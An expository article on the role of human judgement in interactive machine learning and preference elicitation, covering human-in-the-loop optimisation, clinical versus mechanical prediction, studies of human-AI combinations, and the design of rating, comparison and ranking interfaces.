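# The role of human judgement in interactive machine learning and preference elicitation

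## How a person takes part in learning and optimisation

In interactive machine learning and preference elicitation, a computer system shows a person a few outputs, or asks a few questions, and uses the response to work out what to produce next. These methods suit tasks where people recognise a good result more easily than they can specify one, such as correcting the colours of a photograph or choosing a flat to rent.

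Researchers use four overlapping terms for this kind of work. In *interactive machine learning*, a person trains a model through rapid, small, focused updates, seeing how the model changes after each input before giving more. *Human-in-the-loop optimisation* is a search for good system settings in which a person's judgements replace or supplement a computed score. *Preference elicitation* means asking a person questions in order to build a model of what they want. In *active learning*, the algorithm chooses which examples or questions to put to a person. The aim is to need fewer labels (the answers people attach to examples, such as "spam" or "not spam"), because labelling takes time and money.

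### One loop, from first picture to last

Suppose the owner of a clothes shop has photographed a red coat for her website, and the picture came out dull. Her editing program has five settings, each running from 0 to 1: brightness, contrast, saturation, temperature (which shifts the colours between blue and orange) and tint (between green and magenta). Even ten values of each would give 100,000 combinations, and the settings interact, so she can't perfect them one at a time. She lets an optimiser choose the settings and only judges the resulting pictures.

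Ou, Mayer and Butz (2023), in *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality*, built an editor of this kind for an experiment. In each round, their program shows four versions of the photograph, each made from a different set of five numbers. The user drags the versions into regions that run from "terrible" to "excellent". The user can put two versions in the same region, and can put any they can't place in a separate "I don't know" box. A full ranking without ties contains six pairwise comparisons, because the best version ranks above three others, the second above two and the third above one.

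The program uses these rankings to estimate a *utility function*, which assigns each possible setting a number, with higher numbers for preferred settings. Nobody has looked at the vast majority of settings, so most of these numbers are guesses, and the program also estimates how uncertain each one is. It then uses the estimates and their uncertainty to choose what to try next, a method called *Bayesian optimisation*. Suppose the owner has placed the warmest versions near "excellent" and the coolest near "terrible". The estimated utility of warm settings rises, and the next four pictures will tend to be warm. One of them might still come from a region with no rankings, perhaps high contrast with low saturation, because the estimates there are so uncertain that the region could contain a better picture. The owner ranks the four new versions, and the program refits its model with the added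 data.

The optimiser has no data to fit at the start, so Ou and colleagues filled the first four rounds from a quasi-random sequence, which spreads its points evenly over the possible settings. The optimiser chose the settings from round five, and from then on participants could stop whenever they were satisfied. The program ended the task after twenty rounds, so a participant saw at most eighty pictures. One who stopped at the first opportunity had seen sixteen pictures that no answer had influenced and no more than four that the optimiser had picked.

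The owner has to decide for herself when to stop, because training a model has no definite endpoint that the program could detect. Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, contrast this with drawing a machine part in design software, where the job is done once the drawing fully specifies the part. The owner may hold out for the best picture she can imagine, or she may *satisfice*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for stopping at the first option that is good enough.

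### The older workflow

Machine-learning specialists have traditionally stood between a model and the people who use it. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a project in which specialists helped biochemists build a taxonomy of proteins. The specialists ran a clustering algorithm, which sorts items into groups by similarity, and took the groups to a meeting. The biochemists would object that two proteins did not belong together, or that a group was too small. The specialists then adjusted the parameters to respect the objections, recomputed the groups and brought them to the next meeting. Caruana and his colleagues, who ran the project, found this so laborious that they later wrote algorithms that let a person inspect many alternative groupings in one sitting.

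Besides being faster, interactive learning makes it easier for people to see how their input changes the model. In a long cycle, the specialists may change several things at once, and the new model can look nothing like the old one, so a biochemist has little hope of tracing a change back to a remark she made at the last meeting. If she separates two proteins herself and sees one group split a second later, she can connect the two events and withdraw the request if she dislikes the result. Amershi and colleagues argue that this lets people with little or no training in machine learning steer a model by low-effort trial and error.

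A specialist who hears that a group is "too small" can ask what the biochemist means, but an interactive system will usually act on the input as it stands. Dudley and Kristensson put imprecise and inconsistent users first among the difficulties of designing these systems. They add that users who don't notice their own mistakes will blame the software for the resulting poor model.

### Where the four terms overlap

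The shop owner's session could serve several of the four goals, depending on what she keeps. If she saves only the final five numbers, she has done human-in-the-loop optimisation. *The Intelligence in the Loop* (Ou, 2023), the slides of a doctoral defence, defines such a system by its underlying optimisation towards the user's expectation or preference. If the program keeps the fitted utility function and applies it to her next forty photographs, the session was preference elicitation, though her taste in pictures of a red coat may not carry over to a blue one. If she had instead marked photographs as fit or unfit for the website until the program could sort new ones by itself, she would have trained a classifier. This would be interactive machine learning if the program updated quickly and she could see and correct the updates.

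Active learning is relevant to all of this because it concerns who picks the examples. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, gives the key idea that an algorithm that chooses its own training data can reach greater accuracy from fewer labelled examples. A common rule is to ask about the example that the model is least sure how to classify. Elsewhere Settles states the goal as minimising the cost of obtaining labels, in contrast to the "passive" approach of labelling a large random sample before learning begins. Dudley and Kristensson distinguish active learning, in which the algorithm drives the selection, from interactive machine learning, which may use the same technique as long as it leaves room for the user's own input. The photo editor is hard to classify this way, since the program picks every picture and the owner controls only the ranking and when to stop.

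Recommender systems are also hard to classify. Amershi and colleagues offer Amazon's and Netflix's recommendations as perhaps the most familiar examples of interactive machine learning. Dudley and Kristensson accept the label but leave these services out of their survey, arguing that most of them concentrate on capturing data and that users may not even know an algorithm is learning from their behaviour. Excluding them seems the better choice if the point of the loop is that people see the effect of their input and respond to it.

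### Where the methods came from

The oldest strand is decision analysis, the study of how to help people make difficult decisions well. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is its classic treatment of utility elicitation. An analyst interviews someone who has to decide, for example, where to build an airport, and asks about trade-offs, such as how much extra cost they would accept to spare a thousand residents the noise. The answers determine a utility function, which is then used to rank the candidate sites. The person judges trade-offs in the abstract and may never look at a finished design.

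In *Design Galleries*, Marks, Andalman and colleagues (1997) wanted to spare computer graphics artists the tedium of adjusting parameters for lighting and animation. Two kinds of computer help already existed. In interactive evolution, the computer suggests alternatives and the user picks which to explore further, but this becomes unusable if each picture takes minutes to compute. In inverse design, the user writes a mathematical objective and the computer searches for settings that meet it, but this doesn't help if nobody can express the desired quality as a formula.

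A Design Gallery gets round both obstacles by computing a varied set of images in advance. To light one scene, the program generated 5,000 random lights, made small preview images, discarded the dimmest, and built up a set of 584 by repeatedly adding the light whose image differed most from its nearest match in the set so far. Computing the full-size images took about five hours. The user then saw a row of eight images, clicked on one, and got eight more from the same family, with a third row below that, so one path through the gallery shows 24 of the 584 images. The method needs a measure of how similar two images are, and Marks and colleagues observe that people can often supply one even when they can't say what makes an image good. But the program has no model of the user's taste to update from the clicks, and a user whose ideal lighting is missing from the gallery can't ask for it.

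The contribution of Crayons, a tool for designers who wanted to control software through a camera, was to learn from the user's response within seconds. *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) describes how the designer paints a few strokes on an image, using one colour for "skin" and another for "background". The program trains a classifier on those pixels and colours the whole image with its predictions, and the designer then paints over the mistakes. The companion paper, *Interactive machine learning* (2003), named the approach in human-computer interaction research, although Dudley and Kristensson also credit a system that Ware and colleagues published in 2001.

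Crayons shows how much the interactive loop can change what counts as a good algorithm. Fails and Olsen wanted a new classifier within one to three seconds, from perhaps 200,000 painted pixels with some 150 measurements each. Neural networks were far too slow to train, so they chose decision trees, which classify a pixel through a series of threshold tests. To simplify the trees further, they looked for each threshold only in the middle fifth of the values. This lowered the trees' quality, but a designer who could see and fix an error at once got to a good classifier sooner.

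In Fails and Olsen's test, five briefly trained users solved four problems, working on each until the classifier matched careful hand-labelling on 98% of pixels. They took an average of 39 seconds to find a laser spot and 5 minutes 20 seconds to find skin, and nobody needed more than seven minutes for any problem. Fails and Olsen concede that five people are too few for statistical significance. Their figure of "days, weeks or months" for hand-programming is also an estimate, since nobody timed it on the same problems. But the gap is so wide that I doubt a bigger sample would overturn the result.

 

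Crayons users who painted a little, checked the result and painted again finished sooner than those who painted many pixels between checks. Dudley and Kristensson point out that a conventional algorithm could produce the same classifier if it received all the paint strokes in one batch. Interaction helps designers provide the right strokes, because they can see where the classifier fails and paint there. It helps much less when people know what they want and the labels already exist.

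Developers have since used human comparisons to train language models, most prominently through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's comparisons of the language model's outputs, then train the language model to score highly on the reward model.

### Need, preference, judgement, choice and satisfaction

In the Crayons test, hand-labelled images showed when a classifier was good enough. The shop owner has only her own responses to go by, so it matters what she is responding to. Ou and colleagues define a *preference* as a person's inner ranking of options, which nobody else can observe and which may be absent. A *choice* is an observable act: picking, rating or ranking. *Judgement* is the process that leads from preference to choice, and outside influences can distort it. *Satisfaction* is how content a person reports being afterwards. In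 the experiment, it combined answers to four questions: how satisfied participants were with the result, whether they thought they could do better themselves, whether the result matched their expectations, and whether they had felt it improve from round to round. A *need* is what the result has to do to serve its purpose, whether or not the person has it in mind.

A person's need, preference, judgement, choice and reported satisfaction can all differ over one photograph. The owner needs a picture that shows the coat's true red, because customers who receive a different red will send the coat back. She prefers warm, glowing pictures. She ranks the pictures late in the evening, on a screen whose night mode adds a slight orange tint, so she misjudges a cool picture as pleasantly warm. In each round she therefore chooses a cooler version than she would by daylight. After nine rounds she stops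 and reports that she is very satisfied, since the picture is far better than the dull original. In the morning the picture looks cold to her, and it shows the scarlet coat as crimson.

Ou and colleagues agree with the philosopher Daniel Hausman that preference belongs on this list. Some theorists would drop it and speak only of choice, which is attractive because choices are all a program can record. The coat example suggests a reason to keep preference. If the owner's preference were simply whatever she ranked first, her evening rankings would have contained no error, and a better screen would have corrected nothing.

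The optimiser must infer the owner's preferences from the rankings. It commonly does so under the *oracle assumption*, which is that a person answers every question from fixed preferences, with at most random error. Random errors tend to cancel out over many rounds, but the night mode biases every answer in the same direction, so further rounds that evening would only increase the program's confidence in a picture that is too cool. More rankings would not reveal the coat's true colour unless the owner was judging by it, but a colour chart beside the coat would have given the program a reference for measuring it.

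## When a person's judgement is needed and when it is not

With the colour chart, the program can measure how far the coat's red has shifted. It no longer needs to ask the owner about the red, and her opinion in the evening may well be less accurate than the measurement. It still has to ask her about the warmth of the picture, because that question is only about whether she likes it. Designers need a way to tell these two kinds of question apart, since asking people takes time and can make the result worse.

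### The argument that a person must judge

One defence of the human in the loop starts from cases where an algorithm's output conflicts with what people need. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can write down the full objective, meaning everything the result has to achieve.
2. Any *proxy measure*, a computable score that stands in for what people need, therefore omits part of the objective.
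3. Only someone who has the need, or who knows the context, can see what the measure omitted.
4. So when an output scores well but conflicts with what people need, a person must judge it.

The protein taxonomy that Caruana and his colleagues built with biochemists is a good example of a task that needs a person's judgement. Each time the biochemists rejected a group the algorithm had produced, their objection became a constraint on the next round. Caruana and his colleagues could not have written these constraints in advance, because they did not know what the biochemists would find wrong until the biochemists saw the groups.

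Clustering suits the argument because the correct grouping often depends on how it will be used. Holzinger (2016), in *Interactive machine learning for health informatics*, gives the example of cars in a showroom, which a technician might group by engine capacity and a mother of three by luggage space. In *Clustering: Science or Art?* (2012), Ulrike von Luxburg and her co-authors argue that nobody can evaluate a clustering algorithm without asking why the user is clustering the data and how the clusters will be used. Computer scientists have put much effort into optimising clustering objectives faster, but according to *Clustering: What Both Theoreticians and Practitioners Are Doing Wrong* (2018), the gains are small compared with what is lost when the objective doesn't match the intended use.

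Caruana, Elhawary and colleagues (2006) find many reasonable clusterings of the same data instead of searching for a single best one. They then group similar clusterings together, so that a user has to look at only a few that differ in substance. A biochemist, for example, can pick the one that suits her work without having to explain what she wanted from it.

Amershi and colleagues took the protein story from a talk by the project lead, and they do not report measuring whether the constraints improved the taxonomy. The biochemists may have been right about every protein, but they may also have sometimes been defending groups they were used to.

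### Where the argument can fail

When the biochemist says "These two proteins don't belong together", she may mean that the grouping is useless for her work, which she is well placed to know. She may also mean that the proteins are unrelated, and in that case the algorithm may have found a real resemblance that she missed. The conflict alone doesn't show which side is wrong, though the argument treats every conflict as a sign that the measure omitted something. Even if only a person can spot an omission, they can still report omissions that aren't there. In experiments that included simplifying 3D models, Ou found that inconsistent preferences were common and led to worse results.

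Even when the person is right, a better measure may remove the conflict. Holzinger discusses hospitals that want to release patient data without exposing anyone. A standard measure is *k-anonymity*, which requires each row of a table to match at least *k* − 1 others in its identifying details. Suppose *k* is 5, and five rows all read "man, forties, northern district". These rows meet the requirement, but if all five men have the same disease, a neighbour who knows that one of them attended the hospital learns his diagnosis without knowing which row is his. Researchers have since added l-diversity, which requires some variety in the sensitive entries within each group, and t-closeness, which compares those entries with their distribution across the whole table. A person had to notice the original gap, but a program can now check every table for it.

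Holzinger wants to keep a person involved because these scores can't measure actual security. Security depends on what an attacker already knows, which varies with the local population and culture, and he thinks a human is best placed to make the necessary assumptions. This is plausible, though a hospital could also hire someone to attack the table and see how many patients they identify. Omissions often have consequences that anyone can count. If customers keep returning red coats, the shop's records will reveal a problem with the photograph even if everyone who looks at it is pleased. The word "only" in the third premise is therefore too strong, although a person still has to decide that returned coats and exposed patients matter.

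The conclusion also claims more than most advocates of the human in the loop do. Holzinger writes that an expert's knowledge can "sometimes be indispensable", and a later paper, *Digital Transformation in Smart Farm and Forest Operations Needs Human-Centered AI*, says that experts contribute experience and context "sometimes—not always". Both claim that people can be useful, which can be shown by comparing results with and without them and checking that the improvement justifies involving them. Showing that a person is *necessary* would require ruling out every other way of getting an equally good result.

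People have to supply the goal, and they may have to revise it when they see from an output that they forgot to mention something. That doesn't mean a person has to judge every output, or is the best judge of whether an output meets a goal already set.

### Supplying a goal and predicting a fact

The wine trade relies on two kinds of judgement that are easy to confuse. *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, by Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout, reports that a formula predicted the auction prices of mature red Bordeaux better than expert tasters did, accounting for 83% of the variation. The sale settles the price, so the formula's predictions and the tasters' can both be checked against it. A formula can also be used to predict whether a particular drinker will enjoy the wine, but that prediction has to be checked against her own judgement. If the formula predicts that she will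 enjoy the wine and she tastes it and dislikes it, the formula was wrong.

The argument that human judgement is necessary is strongest when the judgement supplies the goal, as the drinker's does. A record of her approval is still only a proxy for what she needs, and the difference matters when developers train models to win approval. The argument is weak for judgements that predict a fact, which psychologists have been collecting evidence on since the 1920s.

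*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) compares two ways of turning information about a person into a prediction. In *clinical* prediction, an expert weighs the evidence, perhaps with colleagues. In *mechanical* prediction, a formula or table combines it by fixed rules. Grove and Meehl found 136 studies that tried both on the same cases, with outcomes that included diagnoses, success in training and parole violations. They counted one method as better only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60% correct against 50%. By that standard, mechanical prediction was better in 64 studies, clinical prediction was better in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a fuller report on the same research by Grove, Zald and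 colleagues, puts the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10%.

The experts lost even though, in most of the studies, they had all the information the formula used and more. In no study did the formula have more information than they did. In one study from 1943, college counsellors predicted new students' grades using test scores, school records, personality inventories, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. A formula that used only an aptitude score and the school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better. Across the 136 studies, experts' training and experience made little difference to how well they did against the formula.

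An expert who knows something a formula doesn't has good reason to overrule it when that fact is plain to see and its effect is nearly certain. Grove and Meehl take up an example Meehl used in 1954, in which a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone would overrule the formula, because the cast is obvious and will almost certainly keep him from going. A parole board that senses a change of heart in a prisoner can't observe it as plainly or be as sure of its effect.

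Grove and Meehl also make an arithmetical argument against overruling a formula. When an expert and a formula make the same prediction, they are right equally often. If experts were right more often than not when they disagreed with the formula, they would beat it overall, and in the studies they don't. Grove and Meehl acknowledge a gap in this argument, which is that experts also depart from a formula by accident, because they weigh the same facts inconsistently from one case to the next. These lapses could hide a smaller number of well-judged exceptions, and Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two. They advise overruling a formula rarely, and only on facts as clear as a broken leg.

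People can also supply observations and let a formula combine them. In a 1941 study, psychiatric staff rated patients with schizophrenia on 30 variables before electroshock therapy, and some of the ratings were highly impressionistic. A scale that added up the ratings with fixed weights correctly predicted 90% of the remissions, while psychiatrists who discussed the patients in conference predicted 52%. The staff's impressions evidently contained useful information that the psychiatrists in conference did not use well.

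### Do people and AI do better together?

Most of the formulas in those studies were simple by today's standards, and most of the studies compared the expert with the formula without testing the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together on the same task. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, containing 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. They expressed each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

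Combinations of people and AI performed better than people alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. But they performed worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (effect size −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). A company that compared its assisted staff only with unassisted staff would miss this shortfall.

The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46, and where the AI did better, the combination fell 0.54 below it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and pool of participants for several tasks, with an AI that was always 73% accurate. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. They classified images of birds with 81% accuracy alone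 and 90% with the AI's help. In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own answer over the AI's.

The kind of task also mattered. In *decision* tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the combination scored 0.27 below the better partner. In *creation* tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, it scored 0.19 above. The creation result is based on only 34 effect sizes, too few to rule out a true gain of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. One possible reason is that creative work is easier to divide, with the person providing the idea and the AI filling in routine detail. In most decision tasks, both partners make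 the whole decision, so one has to defer to the other when they disagree.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people and machines might combine best in generative AI. In a follow-up on generative AI alone, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the effect sizes are for the second comparison, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrinks to 0.20.

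In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. That fits the explanation for creation tasks, but the experiments differed in other ways too, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis to test. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and checked only small samples by hand. The main result is more convincing because it matches the one that people compiled two years earlier.

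Neither analysis refutes the claim that people have to supply the goal. Both included only experiments that measured performance quantitatively, so somebody had already decided what counted as doing well. The 2026 analysis excluded papers that measured only users' experience of the system. An average can also hide the reason for including a person. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions, a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth including if they catch rare but very serious errors.

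### Holzinger's conditions

Holzinger lists cases where a human in the loop can help. There may be too few examples to train on, as with rare diseases, or the problem may be too hard to compute exactly. Experts may have skills that they can't put into rules, like doctors who diagnose reliably but can't explain how. The right notion of similarity may be subjective, as in the car showroom, or the result may depend on context missing from the data. He concedes that there was "little quantitative evidence" that interactive methods were effective, and adds that experiments on them are hard to replicate because nobody can copy the people who took part.

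A shortage of data is a good reason to draw on expert knowledge, but the experts need not judge each case. Grove and Meehl suggest that a clinic without a formula could build one by pooling its experts' opinions, and they expect the formula to do at least as well as the experts. A formula can also draw on skills that experts can't explain. The psychiatric staff of 1941 could not have stated rules for all their impressions, but the scale still used those impressions.

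Protein folding is one of Holzinger's examples of a problem that is hard to compute. Players of the online game Foldit look for new protein structures, and he expects this kind of human intuition to narrow an enormous search. The players propose structures, and a computed score can rank them without anyone's approval. Their help is useful as long as they find good structures faster than software does. That advantage can vanish. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many protein structures with close to experimental accuracy, without any players.

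Subjective similarity and missing context are stronger reasons to think a person's judgement is necessary. More data about cars won't show whether a particular buyer cares about the engine or the luggage space, because that depends on her. Missing context is the weaker reason of the two, since a person can often state it once and the program can apply it from then on.

### Three kinds of task

How to settle a disagreement between a person and an algorithm about an output depends on the task. In a task of pure taste, only the person's own response can settle it. If the objective is fully specified, a measurement or a later event can settle it. Many tasks mix the two, and the designer then has to separate the parts that depend on taste from the parts that can be checked.

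Suppose the shop owner is choosing colours for a holiday photograph to hang in her own hallway. No customer will rely on it, and there is no true red to match. A program could start from settings that other people liked and learn to predict her rankings well enough to save her most of the work. But if she rejects a picture it predicted she would love, the prediction was wrong. A professional photographer's objection counts only if it changes her mind. If she chooses at night, she should look again in daylight, because she is partly guessing how much she will like the picture in the morning.

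A travel website that wants to remove fake reviews can specify its objective, but it first has to decide how bad it is to delete a genuine review compared with leaving a fake one up. That is a choice of goal, which a classifier can't make for it. If it considers the two errors equally bad, it can test its staff alone, the AI alone and the two together on reviews whose origin it knows, and compare their accuracy. If the results match those of the hotel-review experiment, it should let the AI decide. A birdwatching website whose results match those of the bird experiment should keep its volunteers. The travel site's staff should still overrule the AI when they know a fact as clear as the broken leg, such as that a hotel hasn't opened yet, which means a review from a satisfied guest is fake however genuine it sounds.

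The owner needs the colour of the red coat to be accurate in the photograph and also wants the picture to look warm. Her loop went wrong because she had to judge both at once. With a colour chart in the frame, the program can calculate how far each version shifts the red and discard any that exceed a limit, which the owner can base on how much of a mismatch customers have accepted in the past. She then ranks only the versions that pass. The orange tint of her screen may still mislead her about which of these is the most pleasing, but it can no longer lead her to choose a version that makes the scarlet coat look crimson on the website.

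She may also reject a version that passed if its shadows hide the buttons. She hadn't thought to mention that need, and the necessity argument is about such omissions. If the program can measure the contrast around the buttons, she can add a second limit and stop checking it herself; otherwise she has to keep checking. If every version with an accurate red looks too cold to her, she will have to decide how much warmth to give up, because the chart measures the red's accuracy but not how much that accuracy matters to her.

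## Choosing what to ask: ratings, comparisons, rankings or open questions

After discarding the versions that get the coat's red wrong, the program still has to find out which of the others the owner likes best. It can ask her to rate pictures one at a time, choose between two, put several in order, or describe what she wants in her own words. The wrong type of question can waste her time or produce answers that the program misinterprets.

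### What the answers contain

Suppose she rates four pictures from 1 to 5, and A gets 3, B gets 4, C gets 5 and D gets 1. These ratings give the program six pairwise relations: C beats A, B and D; B beats A and D; and A beats D. In general, *n* different ratings imply *n*(*n* − 1)/2 relations. The ratings also imply distances, since D is two points below A, while A is one point below B and B is one point below C. If she had ranked the pictures C, B, A, D, the program would have the same six relations without the distances. If she had only chosen between two pictures, it would have one relation.

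Six relations give the program slightly less information than six separate choices, because some follow from others. If she is consistent and prefers C to B and B to A, the program can assume that she prefers C to A. Four pictures can be ordered in 24 ways, and a program that picks its pairs well needs at most five choices to find her order.

Ratings contain the most information by this count, but their quality depends on the scale. An owner who gives the first decent picture a 5 can't rate a better one higher, and what she means by a 3 may change over the evening. Gajos writes in *Beyond Feature Relevance* that people tend to rate inconsistently unless the scale is well grounded, and that choosing between two outcomes is much more robust. Showing four pictures on one screen should help, because she can check her ratings against one another. Ratings from separate rounds may imply relations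 between pictures that she would reject if she saw them together.

Choosing between two pictures requires no scale, but her choice doesn't show whether she likes either of them, since she may have picked the less ugly one. Rankings have the same drawback, so it is hard to compare pictures from different rounds. The worst picture of a good round may be better than the best picture of a bad one. The program can connect the rounds by including the best picture so far in each new one. It can also let her show how far apart the ranked pictures are, as the photo editor does with its regions from "terrible" to "excellent". This puts all the rounds on one scale, although that scale can drift too.

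### Six interfaces compared

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, tested six forms of question on 360 people. They wrote the paper in 2022 and published it four years later. The participants either

- rated one output on a slider,
- chose between two outputs, or called them equal,
- rated several outputs, each on its own slider,
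- ranked several outputs without ties,
- ranked several outputs with ties, or
- ranked several outputs with distances, and with ties.

Every interface also had an "I don't know" option. Half the participants judged computer-written summaries of news articles and the other half judged colour corrections of photographs, with 30 people using each interface for each task. Each person worked through three articles or three photographs. The rounds followed the same schedule as in the photo-editor experiment. Ou and colleagues had collected data from 635 people, but excluded those who failed checks such as the requirement to spend more than three seconds per round on the summaries.

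People who rated one output at a time went through significantly more rounds than people who chose between two or rated several at once. Choosing between two and ranking with distances did not differ significantly in the number of rounds, but each round of ranking took longer. Ou and colleagues report decision times only as statistical comparisons, but their fitted model implies that a round of ranking with distances took about 1.7 times as long as a choice between two summaries, and about three times as long as a choice between two photographs. A ranking of four outputs gives the order of six pairs, so people who rank can still supply more information per minute. Ou and colleagues also report that ranking took no longer per output than choosing between two, but their detailed results support this only for the summaries. For the photographs, choosing was also faster per output.

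They recommend ranking with distances in general, choosing between two when speed matters most, and avoiding single ratings. Their evidence for including distances is weaker than their summary suggests. They write that ranking with distances led to higher learned utility, the optimiser's own estimate of how much people liked the outputs, than every other form in both tasks. Their results table supports this for photographs, though the differences from the two other kinds of ranking are only narrowly significant (p = .032 and .028). For summaries, the table shows no significant difference from ranking without ties (p = .780) or with ties (p = .390). Choosing between two even scores significantly higher than ranking with distances for summaries, by 0.229, whereas it scored 0.170 lower for photographs. Either the sign is a misprint or the result contradicts the text.

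The summaries probably did not get better in any form either. Ou and colleagues scored them with three versions of ROUGE and with BLEU, which count the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. None of the four scores changed significantly over the rounds. The summaries did get shorter, which was part of the task, and they counted an optimisation as successful if at least one measure improved. But two of the four settings that the optimiser controlled were meant to limit length, so shorter summaries are a modest achievement. Overlap with a single reference text is a crude measure, and participants may have gained something it does not capture.

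The satisfaction scores don't show which form is best either. Every interface averaged above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. For summaries, Ou and colleagues give means of 57.0 for single ratings, 59.0 for several sliders, 63.8 for choosing between two and 73.7 for ranking with ties. But the model in their results table implies 69.3 for choosing between two and 59.3 for ranking with ties, which reverses the order of those two. They have published their data and scripts, so readers could check which figures are right.

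The rating, pair and ranking interfaces also used different optimisers, so part of the disadvantage of single ratings may come from the optimiser. Ou and colleagues did check that all the optimisers beat random search on artificial problems. The three ranking interfaces shared an optimiser that learned from the order of the outputs, and one designed to use the distances might get more out of them. I would follow the advice to avoid single ratings and treat distances as a reasonable default for pictures, but nobody has yet shown that they have an advantage for text.

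### Ties and "I don't know"

When the owner marks two pictures as tied, she has compared them and likes them equally, so the program should learn that their utilities are close. When she answers "I don't know", she can't make the comparison, perhaps because one picture is too dark for her to see the buttons. The program learns nothing from this answer about which utility is higher, and if it records the answer as a tie, it may underrate an excellent picture. A slider left in the middle can mean either "average" or "no idea".

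People also use a tie in place of "I don't know", or the reverse, when an interface doesn't offer both. In the summary task, participants who had to rank without ties ticked "I don't know" significantly more often than those who could tie summaries. Some were probably avoiding a choice between two summaries they liked equally. Removing ties to get cleaner rankings therefore also makes the "I don't know" answers less reliable.

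Ou and colleagues' ranking and pair optimisers discarded answers that people were indifferent or couldn't judge, because the underlying method couldn't represent them. They suggest that future optimisers could steer away from settings where people are indifferent. Optimisers could also avoid settings that people can't judge, to reduce uncertainty, or explore them, to help people be creative. But avoiding every tie would be a mistake if the owner had tied two pictures that she considered excellent. Ranking with distances helps here because it records whether she placed both pictures near "excellent" or both near "terrible".

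### Comparing groups of outputs

Ranking four pictures is manageable, but some systems need hundreds of comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on choices between two outputs. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite a figure of over 700 choices to teach a simulated robot to walk forward. They wanted to speed up this work by having people compare whole groups of outputs.

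Kompatscher and colleagues' program clusters video clips of a robot by similarity and displays them all in a circular chart. The user selects two groups, watches the clips, moves or removes any that don't belong, and decides which group comes closer to the goal. The program turns this one decision into several pairwise preferences by matching clips across the groups. For a group of five clips and a group of eight, it makes eight pairs, so that every clip appears at least once. When the researchers used all forty possible pairs instead, the robot often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

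Ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes training a hopping robot by group comparison and 21 minutes training it by pairwise comparison. Group comparison produced 86.7% more preferences, with a slightly lower error rate (10.8% against 12.8%). The robots trained on these preferences earned an average reward of 1043, against 648 with pairs, and did better in seven of the ten cases. With so few participants, Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim that the difference in reward is statistically significant.

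The 86.7% counts pairs that the program generated from people's decisions about groups, and these may be less useful than pairs that people judged directly. Kompatscher and colleagues tested this by replacing the person with a simulated judge and giving each method the same number of preferences. Group comparison did significantly worse than ordinary pairs when an algorithm chose the groups, and better, though not significantly, when the simulated judge chose them. Real users may therefore gain partly from the larger number of preferences and partly from finding informative comparisons for themselves. The simulated judge had an advantage in finding such comparisons, because it chose groups by their true rewards, which a person browsing clips can only guess.

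Group comparison also demanded more concentration. Even the participant who used groups to train the robot with the highest reward described comparing pairs as quicker and less mentally demanding. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend the method for trained, attentive users and for fewer than 200 clips per round, and doubt that their chart would scale to the outputs of large language models. They had also told participants to judge the robot by its movement to the right and to use height to break ties. Group comparison may work less well for matters of taste, where someone can like two similar clips for different reasons.

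### Questions people can answer

Designers can also start with what people judge well and then find an algorithm that can use the answers. *Preference Elicitation for Interface Optimization* (Gajos and Weld, 2005) takes this approach with Arnauld, a system that learns preferences for Supple. Supple automatically lays out the controls of other software. It chooses the layout with the lowest score, calculated from more than forty weighted features, such as whether a control is a slider. Developers had been setting the weights by hand, and had to revise them whenever they added a new kind of control.

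To estimate such weights, Gajos and Weld's system Arnauld shows a user two concrete designs and asks which of them, if either, she prefers. Decision analysts had measured them with gambles, which here would mean asking the user to choose between a given layout for certain and a probability *p* of getting the best layout, with the worst otherwise. Gajos and Weld doubted that anyone could answer such questions coherently about the buttons on a screen, and had similar doubts about asking users to put a price on each outcome.

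To keep the questions simple, Arnauld first varies only one detail. It might show a light control as a slider and as a drop-down list, and the user might choose the slider. But sliders take up more room, and if every light has one, Supple may have to spread the controls over several tabs. When a small change has such consequences, Arnauld also shows the two complete layouts, and the user may now prefer the drop-down lists. If Arnauld had asked only about the isolated control, it would have learned a preference that was true for that control but led to a worse layout.

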